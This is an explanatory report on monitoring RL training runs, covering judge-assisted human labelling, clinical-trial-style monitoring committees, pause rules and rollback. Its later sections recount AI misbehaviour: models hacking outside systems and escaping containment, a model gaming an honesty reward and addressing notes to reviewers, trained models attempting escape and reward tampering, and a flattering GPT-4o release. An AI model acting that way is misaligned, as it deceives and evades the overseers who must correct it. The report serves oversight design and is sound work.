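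Checkpoints from the same run are probably harder for a judge to compare than most pairs of models. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that agreement between people and models fell when the comparison covered only the best, most closely matched systems.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed theoretically that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, this kind of correction can save at most half of the labels. In Kim's formula, this means R² is at most 0.5. They found even smaller savings in practice. The limit matters most to a developer training its strongest model, which may have no better model to use as a judge.

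Kim suggests collecting more human labels on the kinds of task where the judge predicts those labels poorly. This reduced the number of labels needed by at most 12.9% when R² was 0.8 on one kind of task and 0.1 on the other, and by barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. A simple random sample is therefore good enough for most plans.

### SOLD and its three-way verdict

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) combines a judge's predictions with betting tests so that labelling can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Its method, SOLD, classifies an update as improving accuracy by more than a tolerance, worsening it by more than the tolerance, or changing it by less than that.

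During an RL run, a verdict of "worsened" is a reason to halt, "improved" is a reason to make the current checkpoint the new comparison checkpoint, and "negligible change" is a reason to ask whether more training is worthwhile. If an ordinary test finds no significant decline, the change may be negligible, or there may be too few labels to detect a decline.

SOLD runs four one-sided tests at once on the same labels to check whether the change is above or below each end of the tolerated range. A single test with a 5% error rate would stop when its wealth reached 20. SOLD requires 40 because, whatever the true change is, only two of the four tests can give a wrong verdict, and the higher threshold limits each one's chance of doing so to 2.5%.

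SOLD also chooses which prompts people label. It gives each prompt a chance of being labelled that is at least proportional to how far the human verdict could fall below the judge's prediction. The usual approach, Neyman allocation, concentrates on prompts where the judge's prediction is uncertain. This minimises the variance of the estimate but can be a poor fit for a betting test. Suppose the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version answered a prompt correctly. Neyman allocation rarely selects such a prompt, so its label gets a large weight when it is selected. If the judge is wrong, that one label could wipe out the bettor's wealth, so every stake must stay small.

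Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on simulated pools of 3,000 prompts. On average, Neyman allocation needed 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD, random sampling without a judge needed 2.5 times as many, and random sampling with the judge's correction needed 1.16 times as many. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the correction, and the choice of prompts adds a little. In the hardest case, where accuracy had risen by 7 points and the tolerance was 5, SOLD needed 1,535 labels with a judge that was 84% accurate and 518 with one that was 99.9% accurate. Under Neyman allocation, by contrast, replacing a judge that was 93.3% accurate with one that was 99.9% accurate increased the number of labels required.

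The savings were larger on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, where random sampling without a judge needed 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD. But the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was much stronger than the models being updated, such as Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. Dorner and colleagues' limit applies in the opposite situation.

Preferences would also be a harder case than these tests. In the simulated pools, both versions had the same outcome on 85% of prompts, whereas in a pairwise comparison nearly every prompt that is not a tie counts for one side or the other. The mathematics allows for preferences, but Zhou and colleagues tested only right and wrong answers, so the ratios are a poor guide to what a preference study would save.

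### When DISCERN applies

DISCERN, Balachandran's proposed method of labelling only the cases where two models disagree, needs no labels for the smallest updates. If the two models give different answers to fewer than 1% of inputs, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 1 point. In the replays, 56% of harmless updates passed this way without any labels. DISCERN reduced the median number of labels from 2,906 to 327 in 163 audits of harmless updates where the models disagreed too often to skip labelling.

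The same idea works for RL on tasks with short final answers. If two checkpoints give different answers to 20% of questions, detecting a 5-point fall in accuracy with 80% power takes about 630 questions, but an expert needs to mark only the 125 or so where the checkpoints differ (own calculation). Developers can let a judge decide which disagreements are most likely to be labelled, but the decision must not depend on the outcome. For example, labelling an answer because a user complained about it would invalidate the result.

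DISCERN's guarantees don't cover open-ended text or preference judgements, and Balachandran didn't test any models trained with RL from human feedback. Even if the theory covered free text, two checkpoints would almost never write identical answers, so there would be few, if any, answers to skip.

The two studies disagree about which method needs the fewest labels. For updates with more than 1% disagreement, Balachandran reports a median of 70 labels for DISCERN and 2,845 for a version of prediction-powered inference. Zhou and colleagues found that DISCERN needed 2.9 times as many labels as SOLD, while prediction-powered inference needed 1.16 times as many. A likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues treat the outcome as known wherever the two versions agree, which gives every method DISCERN's main advantage. Each study also built its own versions of some competing methods. For short answers,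 it makes sense to skip labeling where the two versions agree and use a judge on the rest.

### Judge-assisted methods for preferences

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does cover preferences. On data from Chatbot Arena, its method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within about 5 points, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. But a sample whose size is fixed in advance needs at most 385 labels for that precision, even without a judge (own calculation). The method needs more labels because it lets developers check the result after every label. Developers whose evaluators work in fixed batches can instead use the judge with an ordinary test that fixes the sample size in advance.

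*CELEUS* (2026) also lets developers check the results continuously. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than other methods. The judge accounted for less than half of that saving. Adding predictions from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reduced the number of samples by only 10% to 23% when the models being evaluated were much larger.

### A judge that shares the reward model's biases

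Zhou and colleagues warn that a judge can overstate the gain from an update if the judge shares the biases of the signal used to develop that update. Such shared bias is likely in an RL run. If the reward model gives higher scores to long, confident answers, training makes the model produce more of them, and a judge with the same bias then scores the change as an improvement.

Adding more LLM judges may not help, because judges that agree may be making the same mistake. In *M-GATE*, different judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.86, more strongly than they correlated with people's scores.

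Prediction-powered inference removes this bias from the estimate as long as people label a new random sample at every look. Reusing an old sample is not enough, because the error rates of both the judge and the people can change during training. More human labels are also needed when the judge gets worse. If its correlation with people falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the labels needed with 8,000 judged prompts rise from about 600 to about 760 (own calculation). Such a fall is most likely when the model has begun to exploit the reward.

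Developers can allow for this by buying labels in two parts. They first collect 600 and calculate the correlation between the judge and the human evaluators, without looking at the win rate. If the correlation is lower than they had assumed, they buy the rest. Because the decision to buy more doesn't depend on which checkpoint is ahead, it should barely change the rate of false halts. But the correction can only bring the judge into line with the evaluators, so if the new answers mislead the evaluators too, the corrected win rate will be wrong in the same way.

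## Who may see the results and who may stop the run

Once evaluators have judged the answers, someone has to read the results and decide whether training continues. The training team could do this fastest, but its members designed the reward, chose the settings and want to finish on time, so they have reasons to doubt bad news. Drug companies face the same conflict, so in many large trials they hand the interim results to a data monitoring committee, a small group of experts who can compare the treatments while the trial is running.

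### How a data monitoring committee works

The US rules on these committees are mostly advice. FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, though the agency strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) would replace the current 2006 guidance, but the agency still listed the new text as a draft in July 2026.

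The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company or a public agency, appoints the committee's members. Three can be enough. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician who knows how to analyse a trial in progress. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA also suggests adding someone who can speak for patients, such as a person with the disease who is not in the trial. Hayes (2024), in *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees*, reports that comments on the draft of the new guidance included suggestions about patient representation.

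Sponsors screen candidates for conflicts of interest. Members may be paid for committee work, but under the 2024 draft they should have no other ongoing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. Doctors who enrol patients in the trial should not serve on the committee, because knowing the trend in the results might change whom they recruit. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. No committee is fully independent, because the sponsor chooses and pays its members. Overly strict conflict rules would exclude the researchers who know most about the disease.

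The committee works under a charter, ideally agreed before the first patient enrols. The charter sets when the committee meets, what data members will see, who may attend, how many members must be present, and what the committee can recommend. ICH, the international council that harmonises rules for drug trials, also asks for written procedures, relevant expertise, managed conflicts of interest and documented decisions.

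The committee's meetings have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and the trial's doctors can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork with the committee, but nobody shows results by treatment group. Only the members and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session, where they compare the groups. The committee then gives the sponsor its recommendation, usually a single sentence advising that the trial continue as designed.

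The statistician who prepares the closed report is not a member of the committee and preferably has no part in running the trial. A statistician who knows the results and also attends planning meetings can't give a neutral opinion on a proposed change. The FDA warns that even a facial expression might reveal the trend. But an outsider knows the trial less well, and the agency concedes that the older arrangement, in which the trial's own statistician also prepared the closed report, has mostly worked.

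Sponsors have not always stayed out of the closed session. A speaker at an FDA meeting described a trial of HA-1A, an antibody for sepsis, in which the sponsor's vice president for research attended the closed session and saw interim data from two-thirds of the trial. Once a sponsor has seen interim data, nobody can tell whether the data influenced its later decisions. A sponsor that has not seen them can change the trial in response to outside news, such as another study's results, without raising suspicion that interim results influenced the change.

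The committee should know which group received the treatment, because it needs less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. In CAST, the heart-drug trial, the members chose at first not to know.

### Why the committee advises and the sponsor decides

A committee recommends that a trial continue, change or stop, and the sponsor almost always makes the final decision. Under the ICH guideline, a sponsor can delegate tasks but remains responsible for the safety of participants and the reliability of the results. The sponsor also knows about other trials of the drug, manufacturing problems and the budget, which the committee may not know about.

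The sponsor can't quietly ignore a warning, though. If a committee's recommendation concerns serious unexpected harm, the sponsor must investigate whether the harm is reportable to FDA, and the agency asks sponsors to report every other safety recommendation too. The ethics boards that approved the trial also keep reviewing whether it should continue. According to RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors*, ICH's draft guideline *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) would require that, once the trial ends, companies submit records of the committee's deliberations.

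An AI developer that copied only the advisory committee would miss most of this protection. If the head of a training project ignored an internal committee, the company would not have to tell anyone outside. An RL monitoring committee therefore needs more power than a clinical one, or at least a guarantee that someone outside the project will read the reasons whenever a manager overrules it.

### Whether crossing a boundary should settle the matter

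FDA treats stopping boundaries as guidelines. A committee will usually recommend stopping when a result crosses one, but it "is not obligated to do so". A boundary covers a single measure, and the committee may know of other benefits or harms, missing data or a relevant new study. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reports that FDA's final guidance on adaptive trials similarly lets a committee's recommendation deviate from the planned algorithm. CAST and HERS are good arguments for this flexibility. The early result in CAST seemed to cross the harm boundary until late reports arrived, and an alarming trend in HERS reversed.

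The argument against letting people depart from the stopping rule is that the plan's error rates hold only if they follow it. Stopping a run that has not crossed the boundary adds false halts, and continuing one that has crossed it adds missed declines. Commercial pressure is almost entirely towards continuing.

In the worked example, a harm boundary of 1.96 catches the decline by step 8,000 in 91% of declining runs and falsely halts 12% of flat ones. If managers overrule a third of all alarms without being able to tell real ones from false ones, the catch rate drops to 61% and false halts to 8%. A boundary of 2.57 that managers always obeyed would do better on both counts, catching 76% of declines and falsely halting 2.5% of flat runs (own calculation). Developers who expect to overrule a sensitive alarm should instead set a higher boundary that they will obey.

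Overruling the test helps only if the people doing it have information that the test doesn't use. The plan can list acceptable reasons, such as a checkpoint that failed to load properly, answers cut short by a bug, or anchor items showing that the evaluators had changed. It should also list unacceptable ones, above all a rising proxy reward.

A good compromise is to require a pause when the boundary is crossed and let people decide whether to end the run. The pause gives the committee time to look for errors while the model stays unchanged.

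### Decision rights for a training run

The table sets out one way to divide the work in a company large enough to have several training teams.

| Role | What they see | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Pairs of answers in random order, without checkpoint names | Judge answers and report concerns in writing |
| Statistician outside the training team | Every verdict and the checkpoint behind each answer | Calculate the results and pause the run if they cross the boundary |
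| Monitoring committee of three to five people | The statistician's report and samples of the answers | Pause, continue, change or halt the run, and approve its resumption |
| Training team | The proxy reward, automatic signals and the committee's decisions | Pause the run at any time and propose changes |
| Senior executive outside the project | The committee's report, once it has made a decision | Overrule the committee in writing |

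The committee needs a statistician, someone who knows the tasks well, and someone who has trained similar models but has no part in this run. A fourth member who represents users would be useful. None of them should have a bonus that depends on the model's release date.

The main practical difficulty is acting quickly enough. In a five-day run, an alarm at step 8,000 leaves one day of training, so a committee that needs two days' notice would meet after the run had finished. FDA recognises a similar problem in short trials and suggests scheduling pauses in advance or appointing an independent monitor who can act quickly. In an RL run, the statistician can be that monitor, pausing training at once and then calling the committee. Some drug companies use a single committee for a whole development programme. A company could likewise use one standing committee for all its runs, which would be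 easier to convene than a new one each time and would learn how often alarms turn out to be real.

Evaluators will sometimes disagree about whether an answer is correct or harmful. Committee members shouldn't settle these disputes, because they know which checkpoint is ahead. Developers can instead give disputed answers to an expert who doesn't know which checkpoint produced them, much as clinical trials use a separate panel that doesn't know which treatment each patient received.

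Keeping the win rates from the training team reduces the risk that it will train towards them, even though its members are the people who most want to improve the model. If a team that sees the win rates tries several settings and keeps whichever scores highest, it is choosing partly on luck, and over many rounds the human evaluation would become another proxy for the team to optimise.

The team still needs some information. When a drug company must have interim results for planning, FDA recommends written questions, preferably with yes-or-no answers, that reveal as little as possible. A training team could similarly ask whether there is a problem with code, without learning the score. After a halt, the team needs far more information to find out what went wrong. The committee can then release the failed answers, but it should remove the prompts that produced them from the evaluation pool,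 since the team may train the model on similar ones.

An executive who overrules the committee should write and sign a short memo before training restarts, giving the result that set off the alarm, the reason for continuing and the evidence for it. Permission to continue should also expire. If the next planned look is 2,000 steps away, overruling an alarm at step 8,000 would let the run finish without another check. A limit of 500 steps would require fresh labels after about six hours of training (own calculation). Someone outside the project, such as a board member, should receive every memo.

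The training team should not be able to resume the run on its own. Its members may have found and fixed a plausible cause of the decline, but they are also the people most eager to believe the fix worked.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rule that favours pausing when in doubt. Its models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automatic monitors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough monitors. The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards.

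OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". The rule applies to RL training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the model in the activity it covers.

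The rule's main strength is that people who want to continue the run must prove that nothing is wrong. In most organisations, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop an expensive project. The whole process should take about an hour, or 83 training steps in the worked example (own calculation).

In OpenAI's own account, people have to decide whether to pause, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if the three teams disagree. Press reports made the rule sound firmer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the procedures call for an immediate pause, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the pause as automatic.

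That omission could matter a great deal. Suppose each of the three teams independently has a 70% chance of recognising a real problem. If all three must agree to dismiss an alarm, at least one will object and the run will pause for 97% of real problems. If any one team can dismiss the alarm, the run will pause for only 34% of them, and with a majority vote, 78% (own calculation). Teams that talk to each other will not judge independently, so the real differences would be smaller, but the order would be the same.

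Letting any one team insist on a pause also means that more false alarms will lead to one. If each of three teams independently has a 20% chance of mistaking a false alarm for a real one, at least one team will do so 49% of the time, and a majority will do so 10% of the time. A 49% rate is acceptable for a pause of a few hours but not for ending a run. One team should therefore be enough to pause the run, and a majority of the committee should decide whether to end it.

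OpenAI's rule covers security incidents, so a fall in true performance would not trigger it. The default is still worth copying, but with a longer deadline, because evaluators need about an hour to judge a second batch and the committee needs time to read the results. A three-hour pause would take up 2.5% of a five-day run. With a boundary of 1.96, 12% of flat runs would be paused unnecessarily, so pauses would take up an average of 0.3% of training time in flat runs (own calculation).

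Software can pause a run without waiting for a person to decide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Pausing a whole run is a much bigger decision than ending one task out of thousands, but a rule that pauses the run when its win rate crosses a boundary is simple enough to automate in the same way. A tired employee would then not have to decide late at night whether to interrupt a project worth millions.

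### Alarms and doubts that people dismissed

A rule that lets reviewers clear alarms works well only if they do so carefully. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments, the tasks and graders used to train its models, faster than it could check them. Automatic monitors flagged suspicious environments, and people decided which flags pointed to real problems. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

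Anthropic didn't report how often this happened or why. Overload is a likely cause, because the company says problems were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. During a month-long freeze on changes, it found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using, ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with environment builders to make the flags more accurate. Both are necessary, because stricter criteria alone would add to the reviewers' workload.

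A committee can estimate in advance what share of alarms will be false. If half of all runs decline as in the worked example and the rest are flat, about one alarm in nine will be false at a boundary of 1.96. If only a fifth of runs decline, about one in three will be false. In that case, reviewers who dismissed half of all alarms would be dismissing at least a quarter of the real ones (own calculation). A single company may have too few alarms to measure this precisely, but a dismissal rate far above the expected share of false alarms is a reason to investigate.

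A second reviewer should re-examine a random sample of dismissed alarms without knowing the first reviewer's reasons. If only a few alarms are dismissed each year, the second reviewer can examine them all. Developers can test the process by occasionally and secretly including a comparison with a deliberately damaged checkpoint and seeing whether anyone explains the result away.

The release of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows a different failure, in which the people who noticed something wrong had no power to stop it. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users looked good. None of its release checks tested specifically for flattery. OpenAI decided the favourable results outweighed the testers' impressions, released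 the update, and withdrew it within days.

This was a decision about a release, but the same conflict can easily arise during training. The testers had only a vague feeling, and the decision followed the other side's numbers, although none of them measured what worried the testers. OpenAI later promised to block releases over qualitative concerns even when its metrics looked good.

Such a promise would go too far if applied literally to a training run, because with many testers, as with many measures, a good checkpoint will often set off at least one false alarm. Under a better rule, a written objection would trigger an unplanned look in which evaluators answer a question about the tester's concern. If OpenAI had asked people to compare how readily the old and new models agreed with false or foolish claims, it would probably have found the problem with a few hundred labels.

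### The training team, an internal group or outsiders

If the training team makes every decision, it can pause the run within minutes and will often know the likely cause of a problem. But it also has the strongest motive to continue and usually the most faith in the reward it designed. This arrangement is reasonable for a small experiment whose model nobody will release, where the worst outcome is wasted computing time. Even then, the team should write down its stopping boundary before the run.

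A group inside the company but outside the training project can act almost as fast as the training team and can keep the company's secrets. Its members can examine the training code and the model's answers without negotiating access. But they have the same employer as the training team and often own shares in it, so they would fail the FDA's test of financial independence. The group helps only if the head of the training project can't overrule it, reassign its members or decide their pay.

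Such a group can face intense commercial pressure. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars when they paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. They also had to worry about losing customers to a competitor's better model. Pressure can also favor a pause, since each company wanted to appear more careful than the other.

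Public statements are a poor guide to what happens inside an AI company. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Both statements may be accurate, but someone who read only the first would not have guessed that Anthropic had paused anything.

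Outsiders have less to gain from finishing a run, though a company that chooses and pays them still has some influence over them. Their main weakness is that they are slow. After the summer's incidents, both companies arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review what had gone wrong. Such a review can uncover what a company missed, but it comes too late to stop a run.

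Secrecy need not prevent a company from using outside monitors. An outside statistician can calculate the z-score from a list of 400 verdicts and a key showing which checkpoint produced each answer, without seeing the model, the training data or the answers. Neither the list nor the key reveals how the company trains its models. An outside committee member would need to read some of the answers, but companies already show unreleased models' answers to hired evaluators.

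For most runs that may lead to a release, the best arrangement is an internal committee with one or two outside members and an outside statistician. The statistician's contract should run for a fixed term, so the company can't drop someone who raises an unwelcome alarm. A company training a small model for its own use may reasonably decide that this isn't worth the cost and give the work to an employee from another team.

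Outside control matters more when harm could reach people who have no say in the company's decision. If a chatbot's answers get worse, this mostly hurts the developer and its customers, who can return to the previous version. But a model that learns in training to break into other companies' computers can hurt people who never agreed to use it.

### What company frameworks and laws provide

The largest developers have published safety frameworks that set conditions for developing and releasing powerful models. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, much as a clinical committee advises its sponsor. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this framework required OpenAI to slow its work on Astra, an unreleased model with strong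 hacking abilities, until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about the delay.

A company can rewrite its own safety framework. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Such frameworks concern catastrophic dangers, so a run whose answers are merely getting worse would not normally trigger them and needs its own monitoring plan.

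The laws passed so far give governments little direct control over training runs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which could help a committee member whose warning about such a risk is ignored. But it gives no official the power to halt a run. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power mainly covers models already on the market.

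In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

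That objection has some force, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford permanent evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. Limiting the rules to the leading developers, as Amodei proposes, removes much of the problem. The opposite complaint is that the companies' present measures leave too much to their own discretion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an organisation that works on AI standards, told Nolan that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable instead of "ad hoc decisions".

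Requiring government approval for every training run would be out of proportion to the risk of worse answers. For ordinary runs, outside evaluators working inside the companies could still help without approving anything, if they had the right to read the committee's reports and every memo overruling it. Managers would then know, as drug companies already do, that someone from outside the company could see when they had ignored a warning.

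## Pausing, rolling back and resuming after an alarm

After an alarm, the developers know only that one checkpoint did badly in one comparison. The reason may be a real decline, an unlucky batch of verdicts or a software fault. Until they know which, they should avoid doing anything they can't undo.

### Pausing the run and checking for faults

A pause does little harm if the run can later continue as though it had never stopped. To make this possible, the developers need to save the optimiser's state (running averages of recent updates, which affect the next one), the position in the list of training prompts, the version of the reward model and every setting, as well as the model's weights. They should also keep the answers, the verdicts and the key that matches answers to checkpoints.

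An automatic pause can fail. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet without permission. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown didn't work. The run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. In the worked example, that delay would add about 200 steps (own calculation), which would hardly matter for quality. Still, a team that relies on an automatic pause should trigger it on purpose early in every run and check that training stops and the saved state loads.

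Before anyone pays for more labels, the statistician should look for faults that could have produced the result. The worst is a swapped key, which makes a checkpoint that won 58% of comparisons appear to have won 42%. Different sampling settings for the two models can also distort the comparison, as can the loading failures and truncated answers that the plan accepts as reasons to overrule an alarm. The CAST committee similarly asked for a check of the treatment codes. The statistician should run the same checks at every look, because checking only after bad results will catch faults that cause false alarms but miss those that hide declines.

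### Why the first estimate exaggerates the decline

Even if nothing is broken, the win rate that set off the alarm probably overstates the decline, because a checkpoint is more likely to cross the boundary when chance has lowered its win rate. The table shows the size of this effect for 400 verdicts and a boundary of 1.96, which a checkpoint crosses if it wins 180 comparisons or fewer (own calculation).

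| Checkpoint | True win rate | Average win rate observed when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| No decline | 50% | 44.2% |
| Step 6,000 | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| At the margin | 45% | 43.1% |
| Step 8,000 | 42% | 41.5% |
| Step 10,000 | 34% | 34% |

It is almost impossible to tell the first three rows apart using only the alarm. A checkpoint that has lost nothing appears, on average, to have lost nearly 6 points.

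The same thing happens in clinical trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 such trials with 424 trials of the same treatments that did not stop early for benefit. On average, the relative risk (the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials found that a drug cut the risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically find a cut of 43%. The large discrepancies came from stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Most stopped trials have far fewer events than that. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, an earlier review of 143 of them, found a median of 66. Once Bassler and colleagues adjusted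 for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no difference to the size of the discrepancy.

Several statisticians objected in letters to *JAMA*, published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that the comparison sorts trials by their results. A trial stops early only if its results are unusually good, so the stopped group is bound to look better. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a selected subset of its results, and that leaving stopped trials out of an average would itself create bias. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopped trials tend to overestimate benefit, but said that statisticians have methods to correct for this. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that stopped trials still looked too good, with a ratio of 0.85, when compared with an average that included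 them.

The true ratio for a typical stopped trial is probably nearer 0.71. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with known drug effects. In the trials that stopped early, the median drug cut the risk by 39% but appeared to cut it by 55%, which implies a ratio of about 0.74 (own calculation). Raising the stopping threshold from z = 2 to z = 4 reduced the overestimate only from 15.7 to 11.1 percentage points. More data helped much more, and about 250 events kept the overestimate below 5 points.

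An estimate can be roughly right when averaged over every way a trial might have gone, but too high in the trials that stop early and too low in those that continue, as Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues explain in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022). This distinction explains much of the dispute. The critics were mainly defending the overall average, and *Reflections on meta analyses involving trials stopped early* (2013), a later paper from Bassler's group, agrees that pooling all trials with proper stopping rules causes only trivial overestimation. A company studying declines across its past runs should therefore include the looks that raised no alarm. But developers who have just had an alarm should expect the measured decline to be exaggerated, because they are looking at a single result selected by the alarm.

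All these trials stopped for benefit, but selection works the same way when a trial stops for harm. Robertson and colleagues point out that it also affects other measures from the same data if they are correlated with the main one. If evaluators count factual errors in the batch that set off the alarm, that count will probably be too high as well.

### Buying a confirmatory sample

This selection does not affect an estimate from a second batch of labels with new prompts and new answers. Robertson and colleagues advise trialists to decide in advance how they will estimate the effect. The monitoring plan should likewise name the second batch's win rate as the estimate of the loss, because averaging the two batches would keep half the exaggeration.

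If the second batch is part of the halting rule, the first threshold can be stricter than the −1.28 considered earlier. Suppose a z-score of −1.96 or below pauses the run, and the developers end it only if a second batch of 400 verdicts has a z-score of −1.28 or below. Over five looks, this confirmation rule ends about 1.3% of flat runs and catches 89% of declining runs by step 8,000. The second batches add an average of 50 verdicts to a flat run (own calculation).

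The plan must fix the size of the second batch before anyone sees the first. A team eager to continue might check the score after every 100 labels and resume as soon as it rises above −1.28. The team would wrongly clear the checkpoint at step 8,000 about 40% of the time, compared with 2% if it waited for all 400 labels (own calculation).

If the second batch doesn't confirm the decline, training continues from the saved state. The developers have lost a few hours, and they can schedule the next look earlier if they still have doubts.

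### Choosing the checkpoint to return to

If the decline is real, the developers need to return to an earlier checkpoint, but the best one to release may not be the best one to train further. A model can start to exploit the reward while it is still improving in other ways, so its overall quality peaks only when the losses from exploitation equal the remaining gains. By step 4,000, the model may therefore already have learned the form of exploitation that later lowers its quality. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, models that continued training from an over-optimised version never recovered, which supports resuming from a checkpoint further back.

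Returning to step 4,000 discards two days of training. Finishing at step 10,000 would then take 14,000 steps in total, 40% more than planned. Returning to step 2,000, where the model has 85% of its peak gain, would discard another day (own calculation). The extra day is worth losing if evaluators can already see the bad habit in the answers from step 4,000.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that had not yet learned this behaviour. Developers can date a habit like the notes fairly easily by searching each saved checkpoint's answers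 for it. They cannot search for a general loss of quality in the same way, so they have to rely on fresh comparisons between checkpoints.

The most cautious choice is to start again. TechSpot reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model involved in the September incident and plans a new run instead. Starting again would usually waste good training if a run's answers have merely become worse.

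### Finding the cause and testing the fix

Resuming from an earlier checkpoint with the same reward and settings will probably produce the same decline. To find the cause, developers can read the answers that lost, compare the training grader's scores with the human verdicts, and see on which kinds of task performance fell most.

Small groups of verdicts can easily mislead the team investigating an alarm. If the team divides 400 verdicts among eight equally affected task types, the worst-looking type will appear about 10 points worse than average by chance (own calculation). The team should therefore use the first batch of verdicts to form a theory and the second to test it.

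When faults are widespread, searching for a single cause may not be enough. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production RL environments for a month, both because of the backlog of unchecked environments and because some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Such training could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt its review process. It reinstated the flagged environments, more than a tenth of those in use, only after repairing and re-certifying them.

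Anthropic later tested whether such faults do damage by training a model on 80 environments that it knew a model could cheat in. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment and was willing to tamper with its own reward. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how much harm they do when they make up a tenth of the training mix.

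Developers also need to test the fix, and they can't rely on the proxy reward for this, particularly if the fix changed the reward. Comparing the restarted run with the original run at step 8,000 is more useful than comparing it with step 4,000. Two thousand steps after the restart, a comparison with step 4,000 would reveal little, because the original run had lost only 2.3 points at the same stage. If the fix has kept the model at its peak quality, the new checkpoint should win 58% of comparisons with the original run's step 8,000 checkpoint, and 400 verdicts will usually be enough to show this (own calculation). Until the restarted run has passed step 8,000, the developers should treat the fix as unproven.

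### Conditions for resuming

The committee should approve a restart only if the training team can name a likely cause, support it with evidence from the second batch, and describe what it has changed. After a restart, the first look should come sooner than in the original plan. If nobody can find the cause, it is usually best to end the run and keep the best checkpoint.

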